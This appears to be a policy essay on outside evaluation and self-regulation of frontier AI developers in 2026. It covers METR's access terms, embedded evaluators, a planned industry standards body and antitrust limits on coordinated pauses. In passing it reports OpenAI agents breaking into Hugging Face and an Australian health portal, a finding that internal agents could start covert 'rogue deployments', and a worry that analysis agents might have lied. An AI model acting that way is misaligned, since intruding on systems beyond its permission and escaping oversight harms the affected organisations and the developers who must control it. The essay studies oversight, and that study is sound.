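The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents they were investigating. METR says it could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied to it. It noticed no lies but found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

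METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general account of the terms. METR could tell readers if a removal affected its conclusions. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

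OpenAI had good reason to accept these terms, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and an account written by OpenAI alone would have convinced fewer people. Philadelphia Electric likewise became much more responsive to INPO once its reactors were shut down and it needed permission to restart them. An evaluator has far less leverage when it asks to investigate a failure that nobody else knows about.

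### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea, and OpenAI committed to it too. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, so they can observe a model during development instead of testing it just before release.

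Anthropic began with a commercial partner, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

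Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more independent arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its designs because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

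Anthropic plans three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, apart from redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | Not given |
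| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

METR's right to publish may matter more than its desks. Anthropic cannot veto its findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so without revealing the redacted material. These terms had been in doubt days earlier, when Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

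Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank can't make its examiners leave.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article carried by Formosa Deportiva. After Anthropic's announcement, *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (Tom's Hardware) reported that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan of its own.

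OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, and an embedded evaluator learns much less if employees are afraid to talk.

### When a government withdraws access

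Governments can stop an evaluation too. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two new GPT-6 models. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models with Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Politico's sources, cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI had tested another GPT-6 model, Astra, before its release, so OpenAI at least had seemed willing to cooperate.

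The companies had reason to comply with a mere request. Earlier in the year, the same government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A developer might reasonably have feared a similar restriction if it refused.

Anthropic had earlier released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, on 1 September, without letting AISI test it first. It told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access. This decision came before the reported White House request and may have been Anthropic's own.

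The White House changed its mind within three weeks, and *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported the reversal on 12 October. The same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

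British ministers regained access by lobbying the American government, which METR or SecureBio could hardly have done. But AISI had also been an obvious target for the restriction because it belonged to a foreign government. A developer could protect itself against such interference by using evaluators in several countries, though each would need access to the company's secrets.

An American executive order of June 2026 also treated access before release as voluntary. A voluntary scheme can make testing routine for developers that want it, but developers still decide whether to take part. To test a reluctant company's model, officials would need another source of pressure, such as a government contract.

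### What a refusal to endorse can achieve

An evaluator can decline to support a developer's safety claims, or withdraw its support if it learns something new, and tell the public why. It can't fine the developer or delay a release.

METR used this power against Anthropic in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's case that its models posed little danger by automating AI research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not "adequately support its conclusion", partly because the company had relied on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had shown METR five passages cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

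The two disagreed again in November over a later report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Such a judgment hurts a developer only if customers, insurers or officials care about it. It is also easier to dismiss when experts haven't agreed on how to measure the danger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, makes this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could check. She would rather see the evidence made public than rely on private judgment.

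Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that some evidence has to stay confidential and needs experts to interpret it. They are right that details of a model's security weaknesses should stay confidential, because publishing them would help attackers. But an evaluator that refuses to endorse a model should publish as much of its reasoning as it safely can. Otherwise, the developer can present the refusal as one group's opinion and look for another group that disagrees.

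### Shopping for a friendlier evaluator

Suppose an endorsement is worth $10 million to a developer in extra sales, and the only evaluator that customers trust withholds it until the developer fixes a fault. The developer will pay up to $10 million for the repair.

If another equally trusted evaluator has an even chance of endorsing the model as it stands, the developer can try that evaluator at a cost of $1 million in fees and delay, and still make the repair if the attempt fails. Trying is worthwhile whenever half the cost of the repair exceeds $1 million, so the developer will immediately make only repairs that cost $2 million or less.

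| Situation | Most the developer will pay to fix the fault at once |
|---|---|
| One trusted evaluator | $10 million |
| A rival with an even chance of endorsing, and refusals stay secret | $2 million |
| The same rival, but refusals are public | $8 million |
| A rival with a one in five chance of endorsing, and refusals stay secret | $5 million |
| A rival with a one in five chance of endorsing, and refusals are public | $10 million |

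The rows with public refusals assume that customers would value the rival's endorsement at only $4 million if they knew another evaluator had refused. The one in five chance might apply to a rival that insists on seeing the same internal records as the first evaluator and so is less likely to miss the fault.

The example leaves out the rival's interests. An evaluator that needs work may lower its standards if it knows developers can go elsewhere, and even one that would prefer to be strict may worry about losing every client to a lenient competitor. Competition is dangerous when developers can hide the opinions they don't like, but it is still useful because different evaluators notice different problems and a monopoly could become slow or careless.

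Evaluators could prevent this by agreeing on minimum contract terms that let them disclose that an evaluation took place, what they could not examine and whether the developer ended it early. A developer could still hire another evaluator, but it could not hide the earlier evaluation. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

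Some pieces of such an agreement exist. The day before Anthropic announced its deal with METR, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. A group of evaluators has also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would not meet that condition because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

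A developer can still hire a firm that ignores an open letter. Shared terms would work better if large customers disregarded endorsements that did not meet them, or if an accreditation body enforced them. Antitrust law applies to evaluators, so they would need legal advice before agreeing with each other to refuse work. They should agree only on the terms of the work and reach their verdicts separately, because a shared verdict would remove the benefit of having several evaluators.

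In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models in a joint exercise, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Each company could decide which of its secrets METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to a METR thread copied in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Pulling out of a joint report is more noticeable than declining a private test.

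### Whether invited evaluators go easy

Many people doubt that an evaluator will be strict with a company that pays it or gives it access, and financial auditing offers good reason for that doubt. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after their auditors failed to expose serious fraud, and Brundage and colleagues cite both cases to warn against auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. That warning raises a concern about Accenture, although Anthropic's fees may be a small share of Accenture's income.

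METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donors, including philanthropists and public bodies, but it still depends on developers for access. If it worked equally with four developers and one denied it access, it would lose a quarter of its material, and no donor could replace that material. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

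That admission is strong evidence that access influences what evaluators write, but METR's reviews of Anthropic show that the influence has limits. Five months after METR publicly criticised Anthropic's report, Anthropic gave it far deeper access, and three weeks later METR disagreed with the company again. Anthropic may value a critic because a critic's praise is more believable. But neither disagreement forced Anthropic to cancel a profitable release, and a company might react very differently to an evaluator that tried to force it to cancel one.

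Developers also choose whom to invite, so they can favour lenient evaluators even if no evaluator softens its findings to please them. Pooled funding would help if the fund, rather than the developer, assigned the evaluators. For example, six developers could each pay a fixed annual share into the fund, so an evaluator that criticised one of them would lose no income.

The fund could not force a developer to grant access, so evaluators would also need access for a fixed period that the developer could not cut short because of a bad review. A two-year contract would let an evaluator publish several critical findings before it had to ask for renewal. The evaluator would probably become more cautious as the renewal date approached, but it would have less need to if any developer that declined to renew explained why publicly.

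## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A developer that lets outsiders evaluate its model can still release it even if they think it is dangerous. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that could eventually keep such a model off the American market. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body of their own, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without the government oversight Hassabis wanted.

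### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested that the United States set up a body much like FINRA, with federal oversight. AI companies would pay most of its costs, which would be high because it would need expert staff and enough computing power to test large models. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

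The body would choose a set of benchmarks, standard tests of a model's abilities, and decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class". Any organisation with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it lets people download the model. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

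At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that it deceived people or tried to bypass its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis does not explain who would decide that the tests were reliable, but only the government could make them compulsory.

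He expects the body to update its tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help write the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the dangers grew, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A developer with a three-month lead would lose a third of it by waiting 30 days while its rivals did not, though the loss would not grow with each new model if the developer could train the next one during the review. If its rivals waited too, it would keep its lead. The voluntary stage therefore puts a developer at a serious disadvantage only if a close competitor stays out.

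### Whether developers would want the label

Hassabis thinks that being a Frontier Lab "would carry significant prestige". If so, companies might join for the label before any law made them.

But a company would earn the label by building a capable model, even if the model was unsafe. The body could hardly take the label away from a careless developer, because the developer's model would still score as well on the benchmarks. Companies also publish benchmark results themselves, so the developer of the best model would not need an official label to prove the model's capability. The label might be worth more to a little-known company whose customers doubted its claims.

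Some companies might avoid the label. Suppose the label is worth $5 million to a company whose model scores just above the threshold, but the review would cost $20 million in delayed sales. The company would do better to release a slightly weaker version that scored just below the threshold. A market leader could not do this without giving up its lead, so the problem would mainly affect companies near the threshold.

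A certificate for passing the safety tests would be more useful. AI customers might rely on it as airlines rely on IATA's audit registry, and the body could withdraw it from a developer that failed. In the later stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer would need to pass the tests to reach American customers, and that access would be worth far more than prestige.

### The turn to a private body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's 12 September essay calling for an industry slowdown, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information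 reported that the companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, says the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. Both explanations could be right, since the two executives may have persuaded officials, but they can't corroborate each other because they come from the same unnamed sources.

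According to 李's summary, the White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. That gave them a reason to hurry, but left them without the federal powers Hassabis had counted on.

Zuckerberg objects to any industry-wide coordination. He thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, and that customers will not buy dangerous ones. This is a good argument about faults that customers notice, but it doesn't help much when a model harms somebody else, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

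### What the Authority would do

The companies have discussed four main jobs for the Authority. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier safety promises require in practice, and certify independent auditors.

Certifying auditors could be useful soonest, because the developers that signed the White House accord in September promised to hire outside auditors but may choose them freely, as the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes. A respected list of qualified auditors would make it harder to choose a lenient one. The incident rules could set a deadline, which the Frontier Model Forum's published terms lack, and require companies to disclose when they discovered each incident.

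The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. A federal centre already does some testing, but members of the group doubted that it had the resources. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

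To match the British institute's budget, the Authority would need about $80 million a year, or roughly $27 million from each of its three founders. The Frontier Model Forum's budget is about $500,000 per member. The founders could easily afford the difference, so a much smaller budget would suggest that they wanted standards without much testing.

The companies have also discussed candidates to run the authority, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar but had not yet contacted all the candidates.

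Beth Barnes, the head of METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. She would bring rare experience, but the Authority would certify auditors in METR's own field. If she took the post while still running METR, she would have to stay out of decisions about METR and its competitors.

### What remains undecided

The companies have not settled who may join or whom the standards would cover. They did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. The standards could cover those developers later if their models reached the threshold. But a private body can't impose its standards on a company that never agreed to them, and Meta has shown no wish to agree.

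The companies have not described any penalties, so it is unclear what would happen to a member that failed a test, hid an incident or released a model early. Expelling a member would leave only two, so a fine or the public withdrawal of a certificate would be easier to carry out. The founders would also find it easier to agree on penalties now, before any of them knows who will face one first.

The Authority appears to have still been only a plan in early December 2026, since neither the companies nor a major news organisation had confirmed a launch. On 4 December, executives from all three companies attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, voluntary guidelines that King Charles promoted, at Buckingham Palace. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, backed the principles and will spend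 more time on policy. The principles ask developers to share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but their backers did not design them to shape future regulation.

### Rival designs

Amodei wants much stronger oversight. On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, he called for a law requiring developers to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes his call for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". Regulators would be able to block a release, and could also stop training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

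The power over internal use is an important addition because companies increasingly use their most powerful models before anyone else can. Hassabis's tests would protect the public from models on sale, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model, so a test 30 days before release would have come too late to stop them.

Thomas proposes a compulsory industry body that a federal agency would supervise. Developers would write many of the rules but could not escape them by resigning from the body. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

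| Design | Who would run it | Must developers take part? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, early stage | Industry-funded body with federal oversight | No | No |
| Hassabis, later stage | The same body | Yes, to release in the US | Yes |
| Planned Authority | The companies' own body | Not by law | Undecided |
| Thomas | Industry body that a federal agency supervises | Yes | Depends on its rules |
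| Amodei | Government regulator, perhaps with licensed testers | Yes | Yes, and internal use too |

Amodei's regulator would have the most power over a reckless developer. It would also be the easiest for a president to misuse, and the federal testing centre's troubles support Gadinis's worry about White House control. A supervised industry body could pay better salaries and change its tests faster. But federal supervision did not stop NASD's most important members from overcharging investors.

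The private Authority's main advantage is that it could begin without an act of Congress. It could spend its first year developing good tests that a regulator could adopt later. Spending that year negotiating over membership would achieve little that the Frontier Model Forum could not.

### When one failed test stops everyone

Hassabis mentions a coordinated slowdown without explaining how it would start or end. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a way to do both. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers would pause related work once they learned of the result. Each company could resume after studying the danger, adding safeguards and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

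For example, one company might find that its new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Its competitors are probably training similar models. If only that company stopped, another might release a model with the same ability a few weeks later, and the first company would have lost its lead by testing honestly.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, which is voluntary, a developer that doesn't pause faces public criticism. In the second, developers sign an agreement to pause under set conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, whose contracts require them to pause after a failed test. In the fourth, a law requires the tests and the pause.

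A simplified example with two developers shows what a contract adds. If both pause, each loses $200 million in sales. If only one pauses, it loses $500 million and the other gains $300 million. Each developer that continues also creates a risk of an accident, with an expected cost of $300 million to each of the two companies. The table gives one developer's total gain or loss in millions of dollars.

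| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | −200 | −800 |
| Developer continues | 0 | −600 |

Each developer is $200 million better off if it continues, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and lose $600 million each, although they would lose only $200 million each if both paused. Bad publicity that costs a developer $50 million will not change its choice, but a contract that makes a violator pay $250 million will.

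Under the contract, a developer may choose easier tests because failing one would stop its work and annoy every competitor. Competitors may also suspect a trick if a developer announces a danger just as they are about to release a better model. An independent tester that used the same tests for everyone would reduce both problems. The developers would also need a court to enforce the payment, and the court would refuse if it found the agreement illegal.

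### The law on slowing down together

There is a serious possibility that a joint slowdown would violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and notes that existing statutes offer only partial protection. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported on a lawsuit that accuses four developers of such an agreement. The lawsuit claims that the agreement could harm paying subscribers. The companies' public support for a slowdown does not prove that they agreed to one.

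A good motive may not protect an industry body from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court held that Congress had chosen competition and that competitors could not decide for themselves that it was too dangerous.

Specialists disagree about how antitrust law applies to AI. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions necessary for legitimate cooperation. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have argued their case badly. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*,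 he says they should have emphasised shared safety procedures and treated slower releases as a consequence.

Bergmayer's advice suggests a legally safer design, in which the companies could develop common tests and each could separately promise not to release a model of its own that failed. If Anthropic's model failed, Anthropic would stop and warn the others, who would test their own models and make their own decisions. This design resembles Alaga and Schuett's voluntary version more than their contractual one. It is safer partly because it does not bind any company to stop, so it would be least reliable when stopping was most expensive.

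A company can also slow down alone. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and it had no antitrust reason to ask anyone's permission. But six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and few companies will often give up that much voluntarily.

Cooperation can harm safety too. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Members of a standards body could drift into a similar agreement if they treated the minimum standard as a reason to do no more.

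### What officials have said

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" to let developers hold certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one, though his company was already in those conversations. By October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

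Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws covered dangerous products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but also discusses how to organise safety talks.

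Few of these people object to sharing technical warnings. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it. The department has reportedly considered new guidance. Companies can already request a business review, in which they describe a plan and the department says whether it intends to challenge it. Mondaq advises companies to keep the plan narrow and keep making their own commercial decisions.

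The officials' reassurances do not clearly cover a joint pause. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still posed this to its contributors as an open question. The companies could first submit the testing and incident-reporting rules for review and leave any slowdown to Congress.

### Shutting out a competitor

Antitrust law also limits how a body of competitors can punish a company. The Supreme Court considered this in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, did not belong to the Exchange but had private telephone lines to several members. The Exchange ordered the members to disconnect him, without giving him warning or a hearing, and would not tell him why.

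The Court held that the members' joint refusal to deal with Silver would normally be illegal. The Exchange was supposed to police its members under federal securities law, and that duty might have justified some actions of this kind. It did not justify this one, because the Exchange had given Silver no chance to answer. The Court added that a fair hearing would discourage an exchange from using its powers to hurt competitors.

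The Court gave private groups more leeway in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest owned a cooperative that bought goods in bulk. It expelled one shop without a hearing. The shop could still buy from the cooperative at the usual prices, but it lost its share of the annual profits. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, even without a hearing. A court should condemn an expulsion without a fuller inquiry only if the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. Otherwise, the court must weigh the harm to competition against the reasons for the expulsion.

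The Authority could expel a member at fairly low legal risk if nobody required its certificate, because it would then be more like the stationers' cooperative. But if the largest cloud providers refused to host models without the certificate, the Authority would control something developers needed, as the Exchange controlled access to its members. Expulsion would then be a stronger threat to developers, and a court would also examine it more closely.

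The risk would grow if Google, which is both a founder of the Authority and a large cloud provider, helped fail a competitor's model and then refused to host it. Cloud providers would be safer if each decided independently whether to rely on the certificate.

After the stationers' case, the Authority might not owe an expelled developer a hearing under antitrust law. It would still be wise to hold one, because it would have to convince a judge that it acted for safety and not to get rid of a competitor. Its case would be stronger if:

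- it had published the test and the pass mark before the developer took it;
- it gave written reasons and let the developer reply;
- the people who decided did not work for a competing developer;
- the developer could fix the fault and take the test again.

A 30-day hearing would be too slow in urgent cases, such as when a model was already helping people make weapons. The Authority could suspend the certificate for a week while independent members reviewed the evidence, and restore it automatically if they did not confirm the suspension. This would limit the harm of a mistaken decision without letting a dangerous model keep its certificate for months.

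### The critics and their answers

Many critics think the Authority would serve its founders. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect. Stan reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. A person involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work warned that companies and politicians sometimes set up a new body just to answer public concern.

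Hassabis would presumably answer Gomez by pointing to his board of independent experts, with seats for open-source AI. That would help, but his plan also included federal oversight, which the companies have since dropped. The best evidence of the Authority's independence would be a decision that hurt one of its founders, such as a failing grade for a model that Google was about to release.

Developers of open models worry that the Authority might require every member to monitor its users. Unlike a company that offers a model through its own website, they can't watch for misuse or cut off a dangerous customer once people have downloaded the model. Such a rule would exclude open models whether or not they were dangerous. The Authority could instead measure how much a model helps an attacker who has removed its safeguards, and demand monitoring only when that help is serious. Some powerful open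 models would still fail, and rightly, because their developers cannot recall them. Charging dues in proportion to revenue would also help smaller developers.

The Authority has no Chinese founders, so critics can argue that it would slow American companies while their foreign competitors caught up. Mathur reports a gap of six to 12 months between American and Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, so American companies could absorb one but not several. Hassabis would apply his tests to any frontier model on the American market. A private body could not enforce that, but large American customers could demand the certificate from Chinese developers too. Neither approach would stop people from downloading a Chinese model, or a developer from using one at home.

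The critics' strongest point may be that a private body can give politicians an excuse to delay legislation. The White House has already told the companies to agree on standards before it does more. The founders can reply that they are also asking for laws. Amodei has set out a detailed proposal, and Lehane has called for formal standards and a government regulator.

On 10 November, Australia's government announced plans for a regulator and binding rules for frontier developers, after a review of the OpenAI agent that had got into its Medicare statistics portal. Developers would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly or face "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft law. Australia has no leading developer of its own to protect, so politicians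 in Washington may be much more tempted than Australia's to let the companies act first.

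## Insurance, liability and public promises: penalties an AI body could borrow

The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI have announced no penalties, but the Authority might not need many of its own. A court, an insurer or a large customer could punish a developer that failed the Authority's tests or broke a public promise. Developers made several such promises in 2026.

### The White House accord and the Paris call

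On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't unintentionally hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board should receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

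Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, though its measures could later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way to test models. Two companies could therefore hire auditors who asked quite different questions and both truthfully claim to have kept their word.

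Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set some dates, which CNA (2026) lists.

| Date | What the companies undertook to do | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
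| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee review compliance | "Will aim" |

These dates make the accord more useful, because anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is. The board review is the easiest to postpone, since companies only aim to hold it and skipping it wouldn't clearly break a promise. None of the milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so a company could meet all of them and keep bad findings private.

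Ten AI companies and six countries signed a second declaration in Paris on 9 November. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, build ways to shut the models down and help qualified outsiders evaluate them. The signatories will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository.

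Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Clarifying liability could eventually matter more than the developers' promises, because a company that doubts it would ever have to pay for a disaster abroad has little reason to prevent one or insure against it.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk, and BetaKit notes that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the American document. Google and Meta signed only the American document, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call.

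### How earlier promises fared

The Biden White House obtained similar voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and the number of companies later grew to 16. The eight commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

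Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of them scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

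A company could have protected its weights very well and still scored zero if it said nothing about how. The scores are therefore better evidence about disclosure than about safety. Some secrecy about security is sensible, since a detailed description of the defences would help thieves. But a customer or a court can't enforce a commitment without a way to find out whether the company kept it. A confidential check by an outside auditor could have provided that.

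Companies can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for the models it was building. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, Semafor reported. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a careful developer that pauses alone may lose the market to a careless one. But a promise to pause would be most useful when developers are competing. If each developer pauses only when it is comfortably ahead, at most one will pause, and none will in a close race. Anthropic can still slow down without the pledge, as it did when it delayed training its next model in November, but it is now harder for anyone to insist that it do so.

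### When a broken promise is deception

An American company that breaks a voluntary promise can still break the law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and a false claim to follow a voluntary code can be one. Under a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1983, it has to show that:

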